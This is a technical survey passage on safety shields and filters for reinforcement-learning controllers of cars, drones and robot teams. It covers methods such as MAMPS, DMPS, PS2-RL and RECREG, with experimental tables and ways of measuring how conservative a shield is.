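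Whether stopping is acceptable depends on where the vehicle stops. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) gives a vehicle in a steady state as one example of a safe state for urban driving, but explicitly assumes that a safe set exists. Passive safety would allow a car to stop on a level crossing, so the designer must exclude such places from the terminal safe set.

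### One backup for a team of robots

Robots that work together can use a joint backup policy, so they don't have to treat each other as unpredictable. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends model predictive shielding to teams under central control. Its joint backup policy makes every robot brake as hard as possible. The terminal safe set consists of the states in which every robot is at rest and not touching another robot or an obstacle.

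The simplest shield treats the team as one large machine. If the robots' proposed actions would lead to an unrecoverable state, every robot brakes, including those far from any danger. MAMPS instead tries to brake only the robots that need to:

1. Assume that every robot takes its proposed action.
2. Simulate that step, followed by the joint backup policy, and note which robots fail to stop safely.
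3. If none fails, apply the actions. Otherwise, switch the failing robots to the backup and simulate again.
4. If a simulation fails but identifies no further robots to switch, switch them all.

The repetition is necessary because one robot's braking can endanger another. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot to its right, whose path had been clear, will run into it. The second simulation detects this, so the right-hand robot brakes too. The third robot continues with its task.

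The safety proof is the same as for a single robot. Since the current state is recoverable, braking every robot always works. The search takes at most one more simulation than there are robots, because each failed round switches at least one more robot to braking. Trying every combination for 20 robots would take over a million simulations, while MAMPS needs at most 21. However, MAMPS may brake more robots than necessary.

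Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each combination of three or four robots and three or four obstacles. With four of each, the learned policies alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time, although their training had penalised collisions. Both shields prevented every collision, but robots reached their goals much more often under MAMPS than under the all-or-nothing shield, in many cases by a factor of about ten.

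With three robots, those shielded by MAMPS reached nearly as many goals as those running the unshielded policies, but with four they reached far fewer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent conflicts between robots. The braking backup may also have been poorly suited to the arena, which is only 2 units across. At the stated top speed of 3 and braking limit of 1, a robot needs 4.5 units to stop.

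### Agreeing on plans instead of braking together

Aircraft that must keep flying cannot use braking as a backup. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) instead gives a formation a shared backup. As in the earlier formation test of gatekeeper, each follower's backup manoeuvre is to join the leader's pre-planned path, which the aircraft then fly in single file.

Every aircraft shares the plan it has committed to, including the backup part. A follower may adopt a new plan only if it stays far enough from all the others' plans. The distance between two aircraft is the same for both, so the others don't need to recheck their own plans. The aircraft update their plans one at a time, because if two updated at once, each could check its new plan against the other's old one, and the new plans might lead to a collision.

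Aircraft on the shared path must also keep extra distance where it curves, because two points on a bend can be much closer in a straight line than along the path. The proof relies on this path as a permanent backup, but the leader's trajectory covers only a limited time. For a guarantee without a time limit, the path would have to lead into something safe, such as a holding loop reserved for the formation.

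Vielmetti and colleagues simulated a leader and two followers in 100 random environments with 25 cylindrical obstacles each.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Mean formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent gatekeeper | 100% | 6.32 |
| Nonlinear predictive controller | 68% | 4.32 |
| Control barrier function filter | 22% | 7.48 |

The predictive controller kept closer to the formation but collided in about a third of the trials. The followers under gatekeeper left the formation more often to stay safe. The two other methods relaxed the required distance between aircraft whenever they could not find a solution, so they had no comparable guarantee.

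In all five attempts, three small quadrotors also flew through a narrow gate in single file and then returned to formation. Vielmetti and colleagues had computed these flights beforehand, so the test shows that real drones can follow such plans, but not that they can agree on them in flight.

The proof assumes that messages arrive without delay. If a follower adopts a new plan and the message is lost, another follower may approve a route that crosses the new plan. To prevent this, each aircraft could keep flying its old plan until all the others have confirmed the new one, while the others avoid both plans. A lost message would then leave the task policy with fewer options, but it would not put the formation at risk.

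## Training a policy behind the shield

The safety proofs hold for any task policy, so a shield can protect a machine throughout training, including during its first random actions. But the shield also changes what the policy learns. In an experiment from the 2024 paper *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to reach a goal inside two rotating circular walls, each with one small opening. The backup policy slowed the agent and pushed it away from the nearest wall.

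Under MPS, the agent triggered the shield as it approached the first opening, and the backup policy pushed it back. The agent therefore collected almost no data from inside the walls. As training reduced its random exploration, the agent headed for the goal more directly, reached the same wall and triggered the backup more often. By the end of training, most runs still failed to get past the first opening.

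### Which action to learn from

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the shield replaces an action, the designer must choose which action to record. For example, when the car is 14.75 m from a wall and moving at 11 m/s, its task policy proposes to accelerate, but the shield brakes instead. Half a second later, the car is 9.875 m from the wall and moving at 8.5 m/s.

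| Action in the record | What the learner is told | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Accelerating led to 9.875 m and 8.5 m/s | All refused proposals in this state look equally good |
| Executed | Braking led to 9.875 m and 8.5 m/s | The learner gets no evidence about accelerating |
| Both | Braking led to 9.875 m and 8.5 m/s, and accelerating has a low value | The policy learns to stop proposing refused actions |

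Recording the proposed action makes the shield part of the environment. The records stay consistent as long as the shield doesn't change. If the backup policy improves, the shield will accept some proposals it used to reject, and the old records will no longer show what happens after those proposals.

Records of executed actions stay correct, but when the shield refuses a proposed action, the executed one comes from the backup policy. The designer therefore needs an off-policy algorithm, such as TD3, which can learn from another policy's choices. Because the learner never observes the result of a refused action, such as accelerating, it may also keep overestimating that action's value and proposing it.

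Assigning a low value to refused actions solves this problem, but it also discourages actions that are unsafe only because of the backup policy's limits. If the backup can brake but not swerve, the task policy learns to avoid close approaches from which a swerve would have been safe. It may keep avoiding them after the designer installs a backup that can swerve, so a better backup may bring little benefit until the designer retrains the task policy.

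Penalizing actual violations without a shield is a poor substitute. Yun and colleagues tried this on their lane-keeping and quadrotor tasks. The errors below are typical sideways errors for the vehicle and typical position errors for the quadrotor.

| Penalty per unsafe step | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
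| 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

Their shielded policies had errors of 0.53 m and 0.59 m without a single violation.

### Planning a recovery that serves the task

Dynamic MPS, or DMPS, keeps the MPS check but looks for a more useful action after a refusal:

1. Search for a sequence of n actions that earns as much reward as possible, counting only sequences in which the backup policy could recover from every state along the way.
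2. Apply the first action of the best sequence.
3. If the search finds no sequence, apply the backup policy's action.
4. At the next step, check the task policy's new proposal as usual.

The planner maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward for one step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Q is the task policy's learned estimate of all the reward that will follow. It lets the planner take account of things beyond its horizon. For example, a planner that looks five steps ahead can pass an obstacle on the left because Q is lower on the right, where a puddle lies farther on.

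An inaccurate Q can make the recovery slow or pointless but not unsafe. The first planned action always leads to a recoverable state, so the inductive safety argument for MPS still holds.

The planner also improves the training data. DMPS stores each rejected action with a large negative reward and each executed action with its actual result. The task policy can then learn the planner's route through the opening, and as its estimate of Q improves, so does the planner. Early in training, some DMPS agents got through the openings but wandered afterward, because Q did not yet guide them to the goal.

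### Recovery regret

The paper uses *recovery regret* to measure how much return the shield's interventions lose. When the shield intervenes in a state s, the loss is V*(s) − Q*(s, b(s)), where V*(s) is the highest return possible from s and Q*(s, b(s)) is the highest return possible after taking the recovery action b(s) there. Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the shielded agent visits, with earlier states in a run weighted more heavily and states without an intervention counted as zero. It can therefore be low because the recovery actions are good or because the shield rarely intervenes.

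The main theorem states that the regret of the planned recovery is at most of order γⁿ when the planner has unlimited samples. The argument starts with B, the largest error in Q among states the planner can reach in n steps. Such an error enters the objective multiplied by γⁿ. It can make the chosen plan look better than it is by up to Bγⁿ, and the best plan look worse by the same amount. The planner therefore loses at most

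2Bγⁿ + εₘ,

where εₘ is the shortfall from searching with only m samples. The theorem requires a planner whose shortfall vanishes as m grows. B is finite if rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. If the set of states is unbounded, a different set of smoothness conditions gives a bound of order nγⁿ.

This bound is weak for short plans. With a common discount factor of 0.99, five steps of planning reduce γⁿ only to 0.95, so most of any improvement has to come from a more accurate Q.

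The proof also assumes that the planner can choose the best plan. The planner rejects every plan that passes through a state from which the backup policy cannot recover, so the bound holds only relative to the best plan inside the recoverable set. In the earlier example, a car must not stop on a level crossing. If the car has a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a top speed of 10 m/s, and the backup policy only brakes, gatekeeper can still take the car across, but DMPS never will, however far ahead the planner looks.

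### What planning gained and what it cost

The 2024 experiments covered 13 simulated tasks, each with five training runs and a planning horizon of five steps. On the five tasks with fixed surroundings, neither method needed its shield by the end of training. The other eight tasks had moving obstacles or rotating walls. The agent could accelerate in any direction in four of these and drove on two wheels in the rest.

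| Task | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Interventions per episode, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wall, free acceleration | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick walls, free acceleration | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Two thick walls, two wheels | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Average of all eight | 21.3 | 90.4 | 11.9 | 7.3 |

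DMPS needed 76% fewer interventions than MPS on average. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its table.) The benefit depended heavily on the task. MPS did just as well with a single wall. More than 60% of DMPS's interventions came from the wheeled agent among moving obstacles.

A further test on the thick walls varied the planning horizon. Planning one step ahead did not work. Agents with horizons of five and nine steps reached the same final performance, but the nine-step agent reached it sooner.

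On each step where the shield intervened, the planner took an average of 0.4 s to examine about 1,000 states, using unoptimised Python on a single processor core. At 21 interventions per episode, planning adds about 8.5 s. A robot that needs a command every 50 ms could not wait for the plan. It could safely use the backup policy's action instead, but this would be ordinary MPS. Faster code would help, though the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the horizon. DMPS also requires an exact, deterministic model.

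### Training through the correction

PS2-RL, a 2026 method by Yun and colleagues, avoids this search by doing more during training. Its first phase trains the recovery policy, as described earlier. The second phase freezes the complete backup policy and attaches a backup CBF filter to the task policy as its last layer. The network proposes an action, and the layer solves a quadratic program to find the action closest to it that meets the filter's conditions.

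Training then stores only the corrected actions, and the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward, evaluates them instead of the raw proposals. The gradient that improves the task policy passes back through the quadratic program. The policy receives no penalty when its proposals need correction.

Suppose the filter limits a car's acceleration to 0.9 m/s² and leaves its steering free, while the network proposes 2 m/s² and a slight left turn. A small change in the proposed steering changes what the car does, so training can improve the steering. But if the proposed acceleration changes slightly, say to 1.9 m/s², the car still accelerates at 0.9 m/s², so the gradient with respect to acceleration is zero. The network therefore learns to make good use of the permitted actions, but not to propose 0.9 m/s² itself.

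Yun and colleagues prove that a large enough network with the layer attached can still approximate any continuous policy that always meets the filter's conditions. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce the best such policy, and the backup policy limits how permissive the conditions can be.

On the quadrotor, the typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.99 m for MPS, and both methods were fully safe. The MPS policy had trained without its shield, which Yun and colleagues added only for the test flights. However, the comparison is weak evidence for the value of training behind a shield, because MPS also used a different learning algorithm and recovery policy, and its shield switched abruptly instead of making small corrections.

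A separate test better isolates the layer's effect by comparing three versions of the quadrotor policy over 1,000 episodes each. The backup policy is the same wherever the layer is active.

| Version | Safe episodes | Position error | Velocity error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and flown with the layer | 100% | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.26 rad |
| Trained with the layer, flown without it | 0% | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s | 0.85 rad |
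| Trained without the layer, flown with it | 100% | about 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s | 0.45 rad |

Without the layer, the trained policy crossed the ceiling in every episode, by an average of 0.49 m at the highest point. This fits the gradient argument, since training had never required the network to propose safe actions. The layer must therefore stay in place after training.

Adding the layer only after training kept the drone safe but made it fly less accurately. The paper reports that training with the layer reduced the errors by 41 to 45%, which means the errors were 69 to 82% larger when the layer was added only after training.

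The size of this gain is uncertain. Yun and colleagues tested the most accurate of their ten trained policies, a choice that favours the full method. They had also started that policy's training from the unshielded policy in the last row, so it had trained for longer. Starting this way is acceptable in a simulator, but training a real drone would require a safe way to obtain the first policy.

The layer still worked well when Yun and colleagues added two side walls as constraints. The number of inequalities in the quadratic program rose from 110 to 312, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 ms, well within the 20 ms available. The second phase of training took 14.4 hours instead of 12.75. The drone stayed within all three limits in every test episode, with a typical position error of 0.74 m.

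On the lane-keeping task, replacing the hand-designed backup with the trained one gave the policy more freedom. The policy used it in line with the reward, which weighted sideways error about 19 times as heavily as speed error. Sideways error fell, but the typical speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s.

### Learning the backup policy at the same time

PS2-RL needs a model and a finished backup policy before the task policy starts to train. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains both policies together. Its theory covers systems with finitely many states and actions, whose transitions may be random and initially unknown. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, while the task policy learns to maximise reward.

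The rules can depend on past events. In the video game Seaquest, for instance, one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG adds a record of the rule's progress to the state, like the timer described earlier for a multi-stage backup manoeuvre.

The shield accepts an action at step t if the probability of ever breaking a rule is below εₜ, assuming that the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. The thresholds εₜ must add up to no more than ε, the permitted risk for the whole run. RECREG has no terminal safe set and instead assumes that an unacceptable risk always shows up within some finite number of steps.

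When the shield blocks an action, RECREG assigns that action a value of zero and learns as usual from the action executed in its place. Early in training, the shield may wrongly allow a dangerous but rewarding action. Without the zero value, the task policy could keep proposing that action long after the shield starts blocking it. Goodall and Belardinelli criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for recording the proposed action as if the agent had executed it.

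Giving refused actions a value of zero discourages the policy from choosing them only if rewards are never negative. If every step had a reward of −1, a refused action would have a higher value than any permitted one, so the designer would first have to shift the rewards so that none were negative.

### What is safe while the backup is still poor

Like the MPS proof, RECREG's safety theorem holds for any task policy, even with a poor backup policy, as long as the check is correct and the backup is safe enough from the starting states. These conditions can be hard to meet because RECREG may have to learn both the backup policy and the check. Its three versions differ in the information available at the start.

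| Version | Known before training | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities, from which it computes the backup policy | From the first episode |
| Model-based | No transition probabilities; it estimates them by counting | After enough visits to every combination of state and action |
| Model-free | No transition probabilities; it learns the risk of each action directly | Only in the limit, as the estimates converge |

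In the model-based version, the number of visits required for each combination grows with the number of states and with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead and ε′ is its error tolerance. With 100 states, a horizon of ten steps and a tolerance of 1%, each combination needs about 100 million visits, not counting a logarithmic factor and a constant. The combinations also include the dangerous actions the shield is supposed to prevent. The theorem is therefore useful for training in a simulator but cannot protect a real machine learning from scratch.

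The proof also assumes that the backup policy is fixed, but the algorithm updates it at every step. Freezing the backup policy during each episode, as RLBUS does, would remove this mismatch.

Even with a fixed backup policy and a perfect check, the stated bound is slightly too optimistic, because the proof omits the backup's own risk before the shield first accepts an action. Suppose the permitted risk is 10%, spread evenly over ten steps, and the backup's first action carries a 9% risk but is harmless afterwards. The starting state meets the theorem's condition. If the shield refuses the first proposal, so that the backup acts, and then accepts nine actions with a risk of just under 1% each, the total risk is nearly 17%. The guarantee holds if the backup's risk at the start and all the later allowances add up to at most 10%.

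On small tasks, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost every case, averaged over ten training runs. On a small version of Pacman, the exact form of RECREG was safe in 99.7% of episodes, and the requirement was 99%. These figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they exclude any violations from earlier in training, when the agents' backup policies were still poor.

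A machine that must be safe from its first step needs at least one backup policy that already works. RLBUS, described earlier, starts with such a policy but requires an accurate model, which RECREG's two learning versions don't need.

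## Measuring how conservative a shield is

Two shields can both prevent every violation in the same task but differ greatly in how much freedom they leave the task policy. To compare them, a designer needs to know what the best sound shield would allow and which part of each design makes it allow less.

### Where the freedom goes

We can add a link to the earlier chain of nested sets by separating the states that the chosen backup policy can recover from those that the best possible plan could recover within the same horizon. An example is the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with a motor limit of 0.5, a horizon of ten steps, and the gentle backup policy u = −0.25x.

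| Set | Largest \|x\| | Why the next set is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal safe set | 0.714 | Simulated backup runs add states outside the certified region |
| Recoverable by the backup policy | 1.19 | A stronger push recovers the system faster |
| Recoverable by the best ten-step plan | 2.21 | Some safe states are more than ten steps from the terminal safe set |
| Largest control invariant set | 2.5 | The motor is too weak to hold the system beyond 2.5 |
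| Constraint set | 3 | |

MPS can use only the states up to 1.19, while a PSF can use those up to 2.21 if its solver finds the plans. With the horizon fixed, only a larger terminal safe set can extend the range in the third row.

No sound shield can close the gap between 2.5 and 3, because states there satisfy the rules but inevitably lead to a violation. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) shows that such states also exist for robots that follow a fixed motion policy. An engineer can close the gap only by changing the machine. For instance, a motor limit of 0.6 would be just enough to hold the system at 3.

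The room that any sound shield must leave for real disturbances is not conservatism either, but room left for disturbances that never occur is.

These sets describe states, but a shield filters actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a *perfect* filter as one that passes every action that keeps the system in the largest control invariant set, and replaces every other action with one that does. The paper proves that a policy trained to optimality behind such a filter achieves the same long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks a constraint, because the filter removes all unsafe actions and no safe ones.

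In practice, a shield may not need to recognize every safe state, because wrongly ruling out a state doesn't reduce reward if the task never needs that state. Oh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car. The shield simulated a learned backup policy until the car came to rest. There were no violations in five training runs on each of two driving tasks, and the task policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a shield.

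### Four measures and a braking car

Suppose a car is 20 m from a wall. If its backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², the car can stop in time from speeds up to √(2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 m/s. If the policy brakes at only 3 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, the limit is 11.0 m/s. The difference is conservatism if the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², but if a wet road may reduce braking to 3 m/s², 11.0 m/s is the true limit.

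*Coverage* is the share of the largest control invariant set that the shield can use. The weaker backup allows 77% of the maximum safe speed at every distance, so its coverage is 77%. Yun and colleagues found that training the backup can raise coverage substantially.

Computing coverage requires the largest control invariant set, which designers can compute only for fairly small systems. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), for example, plotted a filter's safe set alongside the largest control invariant set for a single system. Coverage also counts every state equally, including states the system never visits during its task. And coverage ignores actions, so a blended filter can have full coverage and still weaken the task policy's commands in almost every state.

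Another measure is the share of time the task policy keeps control. It is easy to record on any machine, but it depends on the task policy as well as the shield. Suppose a bold policy approaches at 11.0 m/s and brakes as late as possible at 5 m/s², while a cautious one approaches at 8 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s². Both start 20 m from the wall, and the shield checks them continuously.

| Task policy | Backup braking | Time under the shield's control | Time to stop at the wall |
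|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 m/s² | 0% | 2.9 s |
| Bold | 3 m/s² | 100% | 3.7 s |
| Cautious | 5 m/s² | 0% | 4.1 s |
| Cautious | 3 m/s² | 0% | 4.1 s |

With the stronger backup, the shield is permissive enough that the bold policy needs no correction. The cautious policy never approaches the limit, so it needs no correction with either backup, and its driving record cannot be used to tell which shield is better. The cautious policy also takes longer to stop than the bold policy does under constant correction, so a low intervention rate does not mean good performance.

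A policy trained behind a restrictive shield may learn the same caution, so the shield's intervention rate can stay at zero even after the designer installs a better backup policy.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as an average over the states that the shielded policy visits, and treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and the policy do not fit together. The rate alone doesn't show which of them to change. The shield also affects which states the policy visits, so the rates for two shields may be averages over different states even with the same policy.

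A comparison is fairer when both shields receive the same recorded states and proposed actions. Some of those actions should push the system close to its limits, as the test pilot did in the F-16.

### Counting safe actions refused

The most direct measure of a shield's conservatism is the share of safe actions it refuses. An action is safe if some controller could keep the system safe forever afterwards. A refusal shows only that the action failed the shield's check, so the designer needs separate evidence of which actions were safe.

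Replaying each episode in a simulator without the shield can reveal some cases where the shield refused a safe action. If the unshielded run never breaks a constraint and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe, every action in it was safe. So if the shield intervened in that episode, the first action it refused was safe.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) reports such figures for a simulated road junction, with 100 test cases for each number of cars.

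| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Cases with an intervention | Interventions in cases without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 23 |

The filter prevented every collision, so it must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have ended in one. The last column subtracts those cases from all the cases where the filter intervened. With five cars, the filter intervened in 23 of the 85 cases that would have ended without a collision. The true number of unnecessary interventions may be higher, because the filter could also have intervened too early in the 15 cases that would have ended in a collision.

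Park and colleagues also prove a limit on how restrictive their filter can be. The filter draws random plans and refuses an action only if none of them is safe. With 757 samples, a refusal means, with near certainty, that at most 10% of plans drawn the same way would be safe. The filter can still miss safe plans that it rarely draws. For example, if it almost never samples a swerve, it can refuse actions that a swerve would make safe and still meet the limit.

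Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness, and their experiment with a single robot among obstacles illustrates the problem. A filter that drew plans around several different candidates intervened at 4,672 starting positions, and one that concentrated on a single candidate intervened at 5,730. Yet for both filters, at most 0.4% of further samples were safe after any refusal. The figure was slightly lower for the second filter, even though that filter was more restrictive and its robot got stuck before reaching the goal.

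### Loss of task return

The loss of task return is the difference between the returns of the best safe policy and the shielded task policy. If the car's task is to stop at the wall quickly, the weaker backup delays the bold policy by 0.7 s. The best safe policy is usually unknown, so experiments tend to compare against the unshielded policy instead. That policy may get a higher return than the best safe policy by breaking the rules, or a lower one because its crashes end the task early.

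Return matters most to the machine's user, but it depends on the quality of training as well as on the shield. Recovery regret, from the 2024 work on dynamic shielding, measures only the loss when the shield intervenes. It would be zero for the cautious driver, even though that driver takes 1.2 s longer than the bold one with the stronger backup.

### Tracing a refusal to its cause

A designer can find the cause of a refusal by replaying it in simulation and changing one part of the shield at a time.

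1. Record the states and proposed actions at which the shield intervened. Keep the task policy and the horizon fixed.
2. For each one, search offline for any safe continuation, using a longer horizon than the shield can afford. If the search finds one that ends in a known invariant set, the refusal was unnecessary. If it finds none, the refusal may have been necessary, but an incomplete search doesn't prove it.
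3. For each unnecessary refusal, make one of the changes below and repeat the check. Restore the original shield before trying the next change.

| Part | Change | Cause if the shield now accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal safe set | Use a larger verified set with the same recovery policy | The set was too small for the horizon |
| Backup policy | Let an optimiser find any plan that reaches the same set in time | The backup was too slow or took a poor route |
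| Error margin | Set the assumed error to zero | The margin blocked the action |
| Switching rule | Try later switches to the same backup | The shield tested the backup too early |

The change to the error margin is only for diagnosis, because a shield without a margin may be unsafe on the real machine. If the margin is the cause, the designer should compare it with measured errors before reducing it. For a filter that corrects commands gradually, the designer can also check whether MPS would have passed the original command. If it would have, the correction rule is the cause.

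When Kim and colleagues replaced MPS with gatekeeper in the hallway, they changed only the switching rule, and that change let the robot reach its goal. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) addresses the same cause of conservatism by simulating the task policy as one of the backups. For the safety guarantee to have no time limit, that simulated run would also have to end in a terminal safe set.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) includes an experiment that changed only the terminal safe set. A simulated drone had to descend through a narrow slot to a goal at height zero. Its backup policy flew it back up towards a hover at 12 m and had five seconds to reach a small region around that hover. The filter stopped the drone at 8.64 m.

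The new method stores small balls of states along successful backup runs. The backup policy steers the drone from each ball to the next and eventually into the hover region, so a simulated run can safely end in any ball. The drone reached the goal with the same backup policy and horizon.

Doubling the horizon to ten seconds, without the stored balls, also worked. A better backup policy would probably have worked too, because at full thrust the model could climb from the goal and come to rest at 12 m in about 3.7 s. Several changes may therefore each remove the same refusal, and the designer can choose the one that adds the least computation. Here the stored balls added at most 0.5 ms per step, while doubling the horizon added about 1.3 ms to the simulation of the backup run.

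Changing two parts of a shield at once makes it harder to tell which one caused an improvement. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) enlarged the terminal safe set and gave it a new controller at the same time. The task controller then kept control for longer in two simulations. In one of them, the original backup already pushed away from the limit at full strength, so the larger set, rather than the new controller, probably explains most of that gain.

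### Filters that see only a learned encoding

A shield that works from camera images can also block safe actions because its *encoder*, the neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, may omit details that matter for safety. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same encoding, the shield cannot distinguish them, so it has to block any action that is dangerous in one of them in both.

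Mootz and colleagues measured this effect in November 2026 using recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome. They labelled a transition a hazard if the backup policy could not recover after the action, and safe otherwise. Two recorded situations almost never have identical encodings, so they grouped transitions with similar encodings and actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

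Suppose there are 100 safe transitions in three cells. The first cell has 60 safe transitions and no hazards, the second has 30 and one hazard, and the third has 10 and twenty hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe transitions are in cells that also contain hazards.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, along with all aⱼ safe transitions in it. It therefore refuses at least

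(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells accepts no recorded hazard and achieves this minimum.

In the experiment, a planner pushed a simulated ball towards a goal in a U-shaped maze, and the backup policy braked it. The filter received the ball's position and velocity, but a block placed at random in the maze appeared only in the images. Mootz and colleagues compared the planner's encoding, a version of it also trained on safety labels, and a separate encoding trained only on safety labels. They set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

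| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's encoding | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner's encoding with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoding | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

A test with 600 pairs of scenes shows that the planner's encoding left out the block's position. The scenes in each pair differed only in that position, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's encoding never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter on the safety encoding did so in 86% of pairs. The overall error level did not reveal this weakness, but the filter on the planner's encoding accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused,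 compared with 3% for the filter on the safety encoding.

The overlap is useful only for comparing encodings with the same number of cells. Doubling the number of cells from 100 to 200 reduced the safety encoding's overlap to 0.37. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoding. The working filters could also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the filter on the planner's encoding refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. Not all refusals come from the encoding. The filter that read the true state had all the relevant information and still refused 26% of safe actions, so its trained classifier must have been imperfect.

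The ball touched a wall in about nine of 150 episodes with the filter on the safety encoding, more than with the other filters. This may be partly because the filters on the other two encodings permanently stopped the ball in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal, and a stopped ball can't hit a wall. The goal test also used a different classifier for the safety encoding, one that rejected 19% of safe actions on the recorded data.

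All these results come from one simulated task and one planner. The labels also depend on the backup policy, since an action counted as a hazard if braking could not prevent contact, even if steering could have. The refusal rates therefore leave out any restriction that the choice of a braking backup placed on the planner.
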